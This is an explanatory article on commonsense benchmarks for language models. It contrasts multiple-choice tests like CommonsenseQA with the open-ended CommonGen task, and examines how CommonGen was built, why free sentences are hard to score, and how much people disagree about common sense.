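# Open-ended commonsense generation benchmarks and multiple-choice tests: CommonGen and the problem of scoring free sentences

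## Two ways to test everyday knowledge: choosing an answer and writing a sentence

Commonsense benchmarks are standard tests of how well AI systems handle everyday knowledge. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, in which the system picks an answer from a list and is right if it picks the one marked correct. In an open-ended test, the system writes its own answer. The best-known open-ended test of everyday knowledge is CommonGen, which Lin, Shen and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name. The system receives a few common words, such as *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, and has to write one sentence that uses them all and describes something that could ordinarily happen.

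*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) divides commonsense benchmarks into multiple-choice and generative evaluation. The two formats differ most in how they are scored. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test from an answer key, but no key can list every good sentence about a dog and a frisbee. Researchers therefore score written sentences by indirect methods, which can give the same sentence conflicting scores.

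### What researchers mean by commonsense

Commonsense, in this field, is the knowledge of ordinary life that nearly everyone has, together with the ability to draw conclusions from it. For example, people know that sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot, not in the pin. A cook who has run out of lettuce knows not to cut up a polyester shirt for the salad. Anyone who sees a very tall person carrying a very small one, and hears that they are father and son, knows which is the father. These examples come from Davis and Marcus's *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*.

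Writers seldom state everyday knowledge because their readers already have it. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) point out in *CommonsenseQA* that little text on the web states it explicitly, which is a problem for a program that learns from text.

Commonsense knowledge has no settled definition. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, describes common sense as a basic ability, shared by nearly all people, to perceive, understand and judge things. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) repeats this definition but notes that no official one exists. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, found that most of the recent papers they surveyed name no defining features. They propose separating commonsense ("Mountains are high") from referenced knowledge, which a person looks up or learns at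 school, such as the capital of the United States. They estimate that about 27 percent of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a leading benchmark, depend on referenced knowledge, plus or minus nine points. Across that benchmark and its successor, the language models they tested did 4 to 7 points worse on the questions that needed commonsense. A single score on such a test can therefore overstate the commonsense of a model that is good at facts.

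### One item of each kind

CommonsenseQA consists of 12,247 questions with five options each. One of them appears here beside a CommonGen item.

| | CommonsenseQA | CommonGen |
|---|---|---|
| The system receives | "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" Options: waterfall, bridge, valley, stream, bottom | dog, frisbee, catch, throw |
| The system returns | One of the five options | A sentence of its own |
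| The scorer has | The correct option: bridge | Several human sentences, among them "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it" |
| The mark | Right or wrong | Scores for likeness to the human sentences and for use of the four words |

Four of the options in the river question are distractors, or wrong options. Talmor and colleagues gave paid online workers the word *river* and three places connected with it, *waterfall*, *bridge* and *valley*, and asked them to write a question for each place that would make the other two wrong. So *waterfall*, a distractor here, is the right answer to another of the three questions, which asks where a person might hold up a cup to catch water. The workers then added two more distractors to each question, in this case *stream* and *bottom*.

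The system outputs only the option it chooses. A program compares that choice with the stored answer and gives one point for a match and none otherwise. The system's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Random guessing among five options scores 20 percent on average, so that is the baseline for this test.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), another well-known multiple-choice test, works in the same way with longer options. In one question, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath. In the correct continuation, she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

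A CommonGen input, called a concept-set, consists of three to five common nouns and verbs in no particular order. The system may change their form (*throws*, *thrown*) and add people and places not in the list. The scorer compares the output with human-written answers, called references, but the output does not have to match any of them exactly. For the frisbee item, another reference is "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee," which describes much the same event in different words.

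Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by accuracy. For CommonGen, Lin and colleagues report several metrics. Most are overlap metrics, which measure how much a sentence shares with the references in words, phrases or extracted relations. They also report coverage, the average percentage of the given concepts that appear in the output. Neither overlap nor coverage directly measures plausibility, meaning whether the described situation could ordinarily happen, so the researchers also had five graduate students compare pairs of sentences.

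The outputs of four language models from 2019 show why the distinction matters. For the frisbee item, Lin and colleagues report that GPT-2 wrote "A dog throws a frisbee at a football player" and Microsoft's UniLM wrote "Two dogs are throwing frisbees at each other." Both leave out *catch*, so each covers three of the four concepts. BART wrote "A dog throws a frisbee and a dog catches it," and T5 described a dog catching the frisbee and throwing it to a dog. These two sentences cover all four concepts but are still wrong, because dogs do not throw. BART's sentence differs in only two of its ten words from one that Lin and colleagues give as a good answer, in which a man throws and his dog catches. A metric that counts shared words will therefore rate the two as very similar. Current models are far stronger than these four, and such errors are a poor guide to them, but the errors are still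 difficult to score.

Once a benchmark has a metric, its makers often set up a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score. CommonGen has one. Dawson (2020) reports in *New Test Reveals AI Still Lacks Common Sense* that CommonGen's makers meant the leaderboard to help other researchers judge which models would suit their projects.

### How a language model takes the two tests

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Wollowski (2024), in the lecture slides *Transformers*, gives the example of the probability that "fish" follows "Thanks for all the". To write a sentence, the model selects a next word, adds it to the text, recalculates the probabilities and repeats. (Many models work with tokens, which may be words or pieces of words.) Writing a CommonGen sentence is therefore close to what a language model already does.

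To choose an answer, a model needs the extra step of scoring each option. In one method that Talmor and colleagues tried, they combined the question with each candidate answer to make a statement. For example, the question of what is usually next to a door, with the candidate *wall*, becomes "Wall is usually next to a door." The model then calculated how probable each statement was as a piece of English, and the most probable one counted as its answer. Other systems attach a scoring component to the model. In the HellaSwag experiments, each system received the story with one ending at a time and scored that ending, and the ending with the highest score counted as its answer. In both methods, the model only has to rank a handful of finished texts and doesn't write any text itself.

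The probabilities depend on a model's parameters, which are its many internal numbers. Pre-training, the long first phase of learning from general text, sets them. Fine-tuning then adjusts them by training the model on examples of a particular task. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that fine-tuning keeps the general knowledge from pre-training. To fine-tune T5 for CommonGen, Lin and colleagues gave it the words "generate a sentence with" followed by a concept-set, and paired each input with a human sentence as the desired output. For GPT-2, they wrote the concepts, an equals sign and then the sentence. At test time they supplied everything up to the equals sign and let the model continue.

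Prompting does not change a model's parameters. The user puts the instruction, and perhaps a few worked examples, into the text the model receives, and the model continues that text. Small changes in wording can matter. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* mentions that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can improve the output. Two systems may therefore be given the same concept-set after very different preparation, one trained on thousands of CommonGen examples and the other given a single line of instruction, but their scores would appear on the same scale.

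### Why the CommonGen authors proposed a writing task

When CommonGen first appeared, in 2019, the prominent commonsense tests were all matters of choosing. The plans of research funders leaned the same way. DARPA's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) suggested evaluating one type of future system on banks of commonsense questions from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with automated scoring and a leaderboard. (The same DARPA programme later paid for part of the CommonGen work.)

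Some of these tests were useful only briefly. A typical item in *SWAG*, by Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), begins with a woman opening the hood of a car, and the system has to pick the likeliest next event, such as her examining the engine. People scored 88 percent, and models at the time scored under 60. Within months, a new Google model, BERT, passed 86 percent after fine-tuning. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT had largely learned quirks of the dataset. On their replacement test, HellaSwag, the larger version of BERT scored 47.3 percent, while people scored 95.6.

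Something similar happened with the Winograd test, in which the system must work out whom a pronoun refers to. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, leading models fell to between 59.4 and 79.1 percent on a new set of problems that was harder to game, while people reached 94. Yejin Choi, who led that work, called a high score on the original test "just a data-set-specific achievement". Choi also co-authored SWAG and HellaSwag, and then CommonGen, so some of the criticism of multiple-choice tests came from people who had built them.

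When systems beat a multiple-choice test, one response is to build a harder one, such as HellaSwag. Lin and colleagues wanted a different format. They objected that existing tests give the system complete scenes and measure only how well it judges them, and that the results depend on which distractors the test's makers happened to choose. Xiang Ren, one of Lin's co-authors, told Dawson that the machine's search space in such tests is small, "usually four or five candidates", and that extensive training makes good performance easy.

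The CommonGen paper calls the missing ability generative commonsense reasoning, which means writing text that describes a plausible everyday situation from limited input, such as a few words. Its first example is the set *apple*, *bag*, *pick*, *place*, *tree*. A person quickly thinks of a boy picking apples from a tree and putting them in a bag. The writer has to know that apples grow on trees, that bags hold things, and that picking usually comes before putting away. The writer also has to combine these facts unprompted and avoid grammatical but nonsensical sentences like "A boy places some bags on a tree and picks an apple." In a multiple-choice version, the plausible scene would already be among the answers.

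Choi (2022) later defended the idea more generally in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, using a drawing of two monsters in a tunnel. Viewers immediately assume that one is chasing the other and means harm, without first considering and rejecting the possibility that the monsters are running backwards or standing on one foot. On this view, people infer a likely explanation directly, whereas a system taking a typical benchmark picks the highest-scoring label from a fixed list. This is a good reason to want a writing test, but it is weaker evidence that models that choose answers well must write badly, since that depends on how the same models do on both kinds of test.

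The early CommonGen results showed a gap between models and people. In the 2020 version of the paper, Lin and colleagues report that the larger T5 model used 95.29 percent of the given concepts on average, close to the human 99.33 percent. But the model scored 28.86 on SPICE, which measures how much the objects and relations in a sentence overlap with those in the references, while people scored 52.43.

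The human score comes from comparing each human sentence with the other human sentences for the same words, as if a system had written it. People scored only 52 out of a possible 100 even though they were doing the task properly, presumably because two people given the same four words will often imagine different scenes. A SPICE score of 52 therefore doesn't mean that nearly half the sentences were wrong, the way 52 percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA would mean that nearly half the answers were wrong. This raises the questions of what each format measures, how to fairly score a sentence that no answer key anticipated, and when the scores of two systems can be compared.

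## How CommonGen was built and what it asks for

Lin and colleagues define the CommonGen task as a mapping from concept-sets to sentences. The input is an unordered set {c₁, c₂, …, cₖ} of three to five concepts. The output is one simple, grammatical sentence that uses them all, in any order and any inflected form, and describes either a static situation or a short series of actions from daily life. (Ordered CommonGen, a later variant, prescribes the order.)

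### Relational reasoning and new combinations

One of the two abilities the task targets is relational reasoning, which means knowing how the things named relate to each other in ordinary life. Given the set *give*, *lay*, *massage*, *table*, GPT-2 fine-tuned on CommonGen wrote "A man gives a massage to a table." The sentence is grammatical and uses three of the four concepts, but massages are for people, who lie on the table. One human writer added a therapist, who isn't in the input, because somebody has to give the massage.

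Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a set of test words, *pear*, *basket*, *pick*, *put* and *tree*. In CommonGen's training data, *pear* never occurs and *pick* never occurs together with *basket*, but there are people picking apples from trees. A person can reason by analogy from apples to pears and write about a girl who picks pears and puts them into her basket.

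"Unseen" means only that a combination is absent from CommonGen's training set. If a model was pre-trained on large amounts of text, that text very probably included sentences about fruit and baskets. Keeping the training and test combinations separate therefore matters most for models fine-tuned on CommonGen, and makes no difference for a model that receives only a prompt.

### From captions to concept-sets

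Lin and colleagues took CommonGen's concept-sets from captions, because a caption usually describes things that occurred together. Words picked at random seldom fit into one scene, and they give *apple*, *fold* and *rope* as an example of a set too unrelated to make a reasonable question. The captions came from three image collections (Flickr30k, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions) and three video collections (LSMDC, ActivityNet and VATEX).

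They first tagged the part of speech of every word and matched the words to the vocabulary of ConceptNet, a large graph of concepts joined by labelled relations such as *UsedFor* and *AtLocation*. Then they counted, for every combination of three, four or five concepts, how many captions contained all of them. Sampling in proportion to these counts gave an unnaturally skewed collection, which reflected the biases of the caption sources. So they gave each concept-set x a score with three factors:

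score(x) = |S(x)| × (distinct words in S(x) ÷ total words in S(x)) × ρ(x)

S(x) is the set of different captions that contain every concept in x. The first factor is the number of those captions, so combinations that people often describe score higher. The second factor measures variety and falls when the captions repeat the same words.

Suppose that twenty captions of ten words each contain all the concepts in a set. If those 200 words include 80 distinct ones, the second factor is 0.4, and the product of the first two factors is 20 × 0.4 = 8. If the captions are nearly identical and include only 20 distinct words, the product is 2. This product equals the number of distinct words divided by the average caption length, so near-copies add little to the score.

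The third factor, ρ(x), lowers the score of a set that contains even one very widespread concept, such as a word that fits almost any scene. To compute it, Lin and colleagues divided the total number of concept-sets by the number that contain the most widespread concept in x. If there were 100,000 sets, ρ would be 5 if that concept belonged to 20,000 of them and 200 if it belonged to only 500.

After sampling by this score, the researchers checked how closely the chosen concepts are linked in ConceptNet. In about 60 percent of the five-concept test sets, none of the ten possible pairs has a direct link. When paths of two links also count, nearly half of the sets are almost fully connected. Most of the direct links are general types such as *RelatedTo*, while the two-link paths more often involve locations, the properties of objects, or the order of events. Lin and colleagues conclude that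 the sets are neither too hard nor too trivial. The analysis supports the claim that the concepts belong together, but distance in a graph is only indirect evidence of how hard a set is to write about.

### The human sentences

According to USC INK Lab, the University of Southern California group behind CommonGen, paid online workers wrote sentences for the 2,500 top-ranked concept-sets in the sample. The remaining sets became training data, with the original captions as the desired outputs. Lin and colleagues wanted new sentences for the test set and the development set (used to adjust a system before the final test) because pre-trained models might already have seen the captions. They also removed some of the training data to limit its overlap with the development and test sets.

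At least three workers wrote about each concept-set. The instructions were to write one simple sentence of at most 20 words, preferably in the present tense and active voice, and to imagine looking at a video or image of the scene. Workers also had to write a rationale stating the everyday knowledge behind the sentence. For a sentence about cleaning a window, one worker explained that a squeegee is a tool for cleaning windows and that people use ladders to reach high places.

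To find careless workers, the researchers used three signals:

- sentences that left out some of the concepts;
- sentences with especially high perplexity under GPT-2, meaning that the model found the wording very improbable;
- the length of the rationales.

They then removed low-quality workers by hand, deleted their sentences and reopened the places to better workers. In the end they accepted 1,492 workers and disqualified 171. They also replaced concept-sets whose sentences mostly made no sense.

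The filtering left in some weak material. In the examples that Lin and colleagues print, one worker's rationale for a sentence about a cowboy is "Have seen it." Another worker, asked for the knowledge behind a similar sentence, wrote about being able to read and write English. One reference sentence for the same concept-set is a fragment that begins with "When" and has no main clause. Such fragments matter because overlap metrics treat every reference as a good answer.

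### Does the order of the words matter?

The input is a set, but workers had to read the concepts in some order, and they might have kept that arbitrary order in the reference sentences they wrote. Lin and colleagues showed the concepts in random order and compared it with the order in the finished sentences. The two differed in 96.97 percent of the references.

That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because four words have 24 possible orders and five words have 120, so chance alone would produce a different order about 97.5 percent of the time on the test sets. The rank correlation between the two orders is better evidence. It would be 1 if workers always kept the given order and −1 if they always reversed it. It averaged −0.031 on the test examples, which is practically no relationship.

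This result concerns the human writers, but a model could still be sensitive to the order of the concepts it is given. GEM, a suite of text-generation benchmarks that includes CommonGen, therefore adds a version of 500 test inputs with the concepts reshuffled.

### Are five references enough?

A concept-set can fit more than one scene, so Lin and colleagues also checked whether they had collected enough references. They had new workers write another round of references and used SentenceBERT, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, to measure how similar in meaning the references for each set were. With k references there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so five give ten. The researchers took the median similarity of the pairs and simulated how it changed as the number of references grew. Both the median and the spread of the scores levelled off at about the fifth reference,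 and they concluded that five were enough.

They reasoned that references are probably sufficient once different people start writing very similar sentences. But the median similarity between sentences can level off while it is still low. Suppose people given a certain concept-set would divide evenly among fifty different scenes. Any two of their sentences would usually describe different scenes, so the median would settle at a low value after a few sentences, with at least 45 scenes still unwritten. The levelling-off shows that a sixth reference would barely change the estimate of how similar two people's sentences typically are, but it doesn't show that the references cover the acceptable scenes. A more direct check would count how often a new writer describes a scene that no earlier writer has described.

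USC INK Lab's *CommonGen Leaderboard* explains that version 1.1 added a fifth reference to each test example and left the inputs unchanged. The larger T5 model's SPICE score fell from 31.60 on USC INK Lab's *leaderboard v1.0* to 28.86 with the extra reference. The other baselines' scores fell by similar amounts, and their order stayed the same.

### What the dataset contains

CommonGen has 35,141 concept-sets in all. Lin and colleagues report the following breakdown.

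| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-sets | 32,651 | 993 | 1,497 |
| with three concepts | 25,020 | 493 | 0 |
| with four concepts | 4,240 | 250 | 747 |
| with five concepts | 3,391 | 250 | 750 |
| Sentences | 67,389 | 4,018 | 7,644 |
| Average sentences per set | 2.06 | 4.04 | 5.11 |
| Average words per sentence | 10.54 | 11.55 | 13.28 |
| Concepts absent from training | – | 6.53% | 8.97% |
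| Concept-pairs absent from training | – | 96.31% | 100% |

The sentences in the table add up to about 79,000, the figure in the paper's abstract, but its introduction gives 77,449. The difference comes from the fifth reference, added in the extra round. GEM lists 6,042 test sentences, the number before that round, which makes the total exactly 77,449.

The test uses new combinations of concepts, and its concept sets are larger than most of those in the training data. About 77 percent of the training sets have three concepts, while every set in the test has four or five. A model fine-tuned on CommonGen therefore has to write longer sentences, with more required words, than in most of its training. If it does badly, the cause could be the new combinations, the larger sets, or both.

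### Weaknesses of the data

Most of the data's limits come from the captions. The concept-sets describe what a camera can record, and the workers were told to imagine a picture. A photograph can show one person handing another a parcel, but not that the parcel was promised last week. CommonGen therefore covers physical scenes much better than motives, obligations or beliefs, which are also part of everyday knowledge.

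According to GEM, the pictures probably over-represent situations common in the United States, and a system may not work equally well for users elsewhere. The benchmark is only in English. GEM also notes that the workers' main goal was speed, which probably reduced the quality and variety of the references.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, report that 83 percent of concept-sets have fewer than two references, and that the training data includes near-duplicates and incomplete sentences. Training sets average about two references each, so if 83 percent have only one, the others must have about seven each. For most concept-sets, a model therefore has only one example of how to combine the words. Even when a set has several references, they can be very similar. Two of the captions for *ski*, *mountain* and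 *skier* are "Skier skis down the mountain" and "Three skiers are skiing on a snowy mountain."

Zhang and colleagues tested how useful this training data is by fine-tuning eleven models of 1 to 27 billion parameters on it. GPT-4o then compared each model's test sentences with human ones. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's sentence or called the two equal. Training on the CommonGen captions raised this rate for five models, lowered it for five and left one unchanged. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate, for example, fell from 42.9 to 32.5 percent.

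The researchers also built a replacement called CommonSyn, with about four sentences per concept-set, all written by a language model. All eleven models did better after training on CommonSyn than on the captions. GPT-4o may be somewhat biased toward the style of language-model text, which would exaggerate the advantage. Still, training on the captions made several models worse than they had been with no extra training.

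### Related tasks

*DimonGen* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the system only two concepts and asks for several sentences that relate them in different ways. Dogs can herd sheep, for example, but they can also attack them. Liu and colleagues built the data by regrouping CommonGen's sentences around pairs of concepts, and used ConceptNet to check that each pair was connected. To reduce near-duplicates, they removed sentences whose similarity to another reference exceeded 0.75 (1 means identical), and kept three to five references per pair. The test set has 1,181 pairs. Because the sentences still come from CommonGen, they mostly describe what a picture could show.

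Other tasks replace the list of words with a situation to explain. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced abductive generation, in which the system reads two observations and writes what might have happened between them. For example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work, and later she comes home to a mess. A plausible explanation is that a thief broke in. The dataset has about 20,000 pairs of observations, taken from the beginnings and endings of five-sentence stories, and more than 200,000 explanations. No words are required, so coverage does not apply, but the explanation has to fit both observations. The same data supports a multiple-choice version, in which the system picks the more likely of two explanations.

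Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, created ComVE, a set of 11,997 items about statements that make no sense, such as "John put an elephant into the fridge". In one part of the task, the system chooses the best of three reasons why the statement is nonsensical. In another, it writes its own reason for the same statement, and the scorer compares this with three written by people. A good reason is that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge. Wang and colleagues told the human writers not to simply insert "not" into the statement. The items also cover social knowledge that captions rarely express, such as how a mother feels when her son gets high grades.

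Zhang and colleagues used both of these tasks to test whether training on CommonGen helps with other kinds of writing. After the training, Llama-3.1-8B's win-or-tie rate against human answers fell from 75.3 to 41.7 percent on ComVE and from 54.6 to 25.9 percent on abductive generation. When asked why it makes no sense to use sugar to make coffee sour, the fine-tuned model wrote, "The image shows sugar is added to make coffee sour," although there was no image. The model had picked up the habits of caption writers during training.

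Researchers have also extended the task beyond English. KoCommonGEN v2 tests Korean, and MULTICOM covers English, Spanish, Dutch and Valencian, the variety of Catalan spoken in Spain's Valencian Community. Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?*, built MULTICOM from COCOTEROS, an existing Spanish dataset. Each input has three keywords and an optional context passage, and the test set has 969 inputs per language. The researchers also added a nonsensical sentence with the same keywords to each item, so they could check whether a model's output was closer to the sensible sentence or the nonsensical one.

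The models wrote more sensible sentences in English than in any other language tested. The result was broadly the same across automatic metrics, two model judges and human ratings, although the gap was smaller for the EuroLLM and Salamandra model families, whose developers had paid special attention to other languages. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger systems now in use.

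Part of the gap may also come from the test itself. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic tools were developed mainly for English and that the model judges' instructions were also in English. The human check covered one model and 20 items per language, with Catalan speakers in place of Valencian speakers. The items were machine-translated from Spanish, and the Dutch version was translated from the English translation. When a translated keyword was missing from its sentence, the researchers had another language model correct the keyword or replace it with another word from the sentence, so the three keywords are not always the same across the four languages.

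## Why a free sentence is harder to score than a chosen option

To mark an answer, someone or something has to decide whether it is one of the right ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put this formally. Let Q be a question, R the response a model writes, and A(Q) the acceptable-answer set, which contains every output that would count as correct. The marker has to decide whether

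R ∈ A(Q)

that is, whether R is a member of the set. If the set has one member, a program can compare R with it letter by letter. Most questions have many acceptable answers, though, because people can express the same point in many ways, and nobody can efficiently list them all.

A multiple-choice test avoids this problem by changing the input. The model receives the question Q with one correct answer, a, from the set A(Q) and several wrong answers. It is right only if it returns a, so the scorer can ignore the other members of A(Q) and just compare two short strings. Chandak and colleagues argue that this also changes the task from producing a correct answer to telling it apart from wrong ones, so a model can use choice-only shortcuts (finding the correct option without reading the question).

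### Six sentences for one concept-set

Suppose that six systems receive *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw* and return these sentences.

| Sentence | What the marker has to decide |
|---|---|
| A girl throws a frisbee and her dog catches it. | Whether this is an ordinary scene |
| The dog leapt up and caught the frisbee its owner had thrown. | Whether *caught* and *thrown* count as *catch* and *throw*, and whether the new wording is equally good |
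| The goalkeeper catches a stray dog and throws its frisbee off the pitch. | Whether a rare scene is plausible enough |
| A girl throws her dog and a frisbee catches it. | Whether the scene is possible at all, since the grammar and the required words are in order |
| A girl throws a frisbee for her dog. | How much a sensible sentence should lose for leaving out *catch* |
| On a warm afternoon in the park, a girl who has finished her homework throws a red frisbee across the grass, and her dog, which was asleep under a bench, wakes up, runs after it and catches it. | Whether 38 words still make the one simple sentence that the task asks for |

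The sentence in which the girl throws her dog uses the same ten words as the one in which she throws the frisbee, so a marker cannot distinguish them by counting words and needs to know something about dogs and frisbees.

A multiple-choice version might ask what a dog will probably do when someone throws it a frisbee, and offer *catch it*, *fold it*, *read it*, *paint it* and *lend it*. A program can mark the answer without any knowledge of dogs or frisbees, because the person who wrote the question has already decided that *catch it* is right and the rest are wrong. That person made the judgment once, before any system took the test.

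### What makes the marking difficult

A concept-set has far more acceptable sentences than anyone could write down. Ten possible throwers, ten places and five ways of arranging the sentence already give 500 versions of the ordinary frisbee scene, while CommonGen has about five reference sentences for each concept-set in its test data. Even exam questions can lack a single answer once their options are removed. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and kept only the questions that still had a single, specific answer, they discarded more than half of the data.

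Correctness can also be a matter of degree. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) give the example of a falling wine glass, which will very likely break but could bounce if it lands on a trampoline. They had people rate answers on a five-point scale: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. The goalkeeper sentence might get a 2 or a 3 on this scale, so whether it is acceptable depends on the threshold the marker chooses. A multiple-choice question needs no threshold, because the correct option only has to be better than the others. In the CommonsenseQA questions that Palta and colleagues tested, the second-highest-rated option averaged 3.23, slightly above "plausible". Many answers marked wrong in the key might therefore be accepted if a model wrote them freely.

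A sentence has several qualities, and there is no obviously right way to combine them into a single score. If coverage and plausibility each count for half, the sentence without *catch* gets 0.875 (three-quarters of the coverage marks and all of the plausibility marks), and the one about throwing the dog gets 0.5. If the marker rejects any sentence that omits a concept or describes an impossible scene, both get zero. If only coverage counts, the dog-throwing sentence scores higher.

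Written answers also lack a fixed chance level like the 20 percent expected from guessing on CommonsenseQA. A system that strung random words together would almost never produce an acceptable sentence, but it might still score above zero on an overlap metric, by an amount that depends on the metric and the references. Readers therefore can't tell from the larger T5 model's SPICE score of 28.86 alone how far the model is above guesswork.

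Human judges can mark free sentences, but this is slow. The graders in Chandak and colleagues' study, who used web searches and calculators, spent more than a minute on each response. A CommonGen sentence takes less time. At 20 seconds each, one person could mark a system's 1,497 test sentences in a little over eight hours. Having three judges mark ten systems would take about 250 hours and cost some $3,700 at the $15 an hour that Palta and colleagues paid. Each new system adds to the cost, whereas the makers of a multiple-choice test pay for the answer key once.

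### How far people agree about common sense

Human marks also depend on the marker. Chandak and colleagues assume that a marker can establish whether an answer is correct, so that A(Q) is well defined. When markers judge plausibility, this assumption holds only to the extent that people agree about it.

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, point out that nobody had measured how widely people share commonsense knowledge. They had 2,046 people rate 4,407 short claims. According to *Commonsensicality*, an article from the researchers' own laboratory, CSSLab, each person saw 50 random claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. Plain factual statements about the physical world came closest to being common sense. Penn Today reports that age, education and political leaning made no significant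 difference to a person's score, but people who were better at understanding others' thoughts tended to score higher.

Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all share the same beliefs. Their measure, "pq common sense", gives the fraction q of claims that a fraction p of the population holds in common. Most of the groups they found contained either few people or few claims. Larger groups shared fewer beliefs, which is unavoidable because adding a person cannot lengthen the list of shared beliefs. The informative part is how quickly the list shrinks. That estimate relies partly on prediction, since each person had rated only about 1 percent of the claims and a statistical model filled in the rest.

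Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the same ratings to compare people with 35 language models. They score each statement in two parts. If d is the share of people who agree with it, consensus is

c = 2 × |d − 0.5|

which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Awareness, a, is the share who correctly predict the majority's view. The statement's overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(c × a). For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of them expected most others to agree. Consensus is therefore 0.73, awareness 0.95 and the overall score 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of just 0.14.

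Nguyen and colleagues report that statements of fact scored an average of 9.38 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. To test how stable the scores were, they repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and scored every statement separately in each half. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.60. Part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 must come from small samples, because each statement had about 23 raters, or 11 or 12 per half. The best language model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores.

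The researchers also scored each model as if it were another survey respondent, by how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 percent of people. These results don't show that the models were wrong about everyday life. A model that rejects the saying about showing up loses a mark, as do the nine people who rejected it. The majority also consists only of American residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

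These studies probably overstate how much CommonGen markers would disagree, because people argue more about sayings and political claims than about a sentence describing a dog with a frisbee. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) studied a closer case in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. Five online workers judged each of 2,000 simple sentences from ComVE, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", as plausible or implausible. The workers were unanimous on 1,249 sentences, split four to one on 497 and three to two on 254.

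Some of this disagreement is carelessness. If every worker made random mistakes on 9 percent of the sentences, about 62 percent of the sentences would still get a unanimous verdict, which matches the actual figure. But only about 7 percent would split three to two, and nearly 13 percent did. Some sentences therefore divided people more than uniform carelessness would explain. The choice of marker probably matters little for most simple sentences but a good deal for a minority.

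That minority can affect a system's score. Kejriwal and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group. Its answers matched the workers' majority view on 95 percent of the unanimous sentences, 90 percent of those with one dissenter and 70 percent of the closely split ones. When the researchers scored the closely split sentences against ComVE's official labels instead, ChatGPT's accuracy rose to 76 percent.

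### The same disagreement behind an answer key

Multiple-choice tests involve these disagreements too, but their makers settle them when they write the key, and the published score doesn't show this. Palta and colleagues took 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, a test about social situations, and had five people rate each option without seeing the others. In 22.4 percent of the questions, the highest-rated option was not the one in the key. In one of these, Ash has retaken a failed test and redeemed themselves, and the system has to say how Ash will feel. The raters gave *proud* 4.8 out of 5, *relieved* 4.2 and *accomplished* 3.6. All three are plausible, but the answer in the key is not *proud*.

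When other people saw all the options together and picked the best, their majority choice matched the key in more than 87 percent of questions. This usual way of checking a key therefore misses some of the problems that show up when people rate each option separately. With only five raters per option, a few of the mismatches between the ratings and the key could be due to chance. But Palta and colleagues inspected the mismatched questions by hand and found ambiguity, or options that didn't fit the question, much more often than in a comparison sample. GPT-4's answer matched the key on only 59.3 percent of the mismatched CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 92.0 percent of the others.

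Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, found even lower agreement. They had 117 people answer 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, and the answers matched the official labels 69.7 percent of the time on average. The figure was 68 percent for Social IQa and 45 percent for a task on recognizing supportive language, where guessing would be expected to give 50 percent. Ying and colleagues chose subjective topics such as humour and morality, and participants rated each answer on a sliding scale instead of picking one, so the average is not a fair estimate for commonsense tests in general.

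Carelessness and unclear instructions can spoil an answer key. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) add a subtler problem, legitimate disagreement. A model can learn from a benchmark's training data which answer people usually give to contested questions. It may then outscore every individual person and seem to have superhuman common sense, because people give their own judgment rather than guess the most popular answer.

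Question writers may not notice how contested their answers are. In the experiments in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, people tended to believe that about two-thirds of the other participants would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Most thought they were in the majority even when practically nobody shared their answer.

### Free answers that are easy to check

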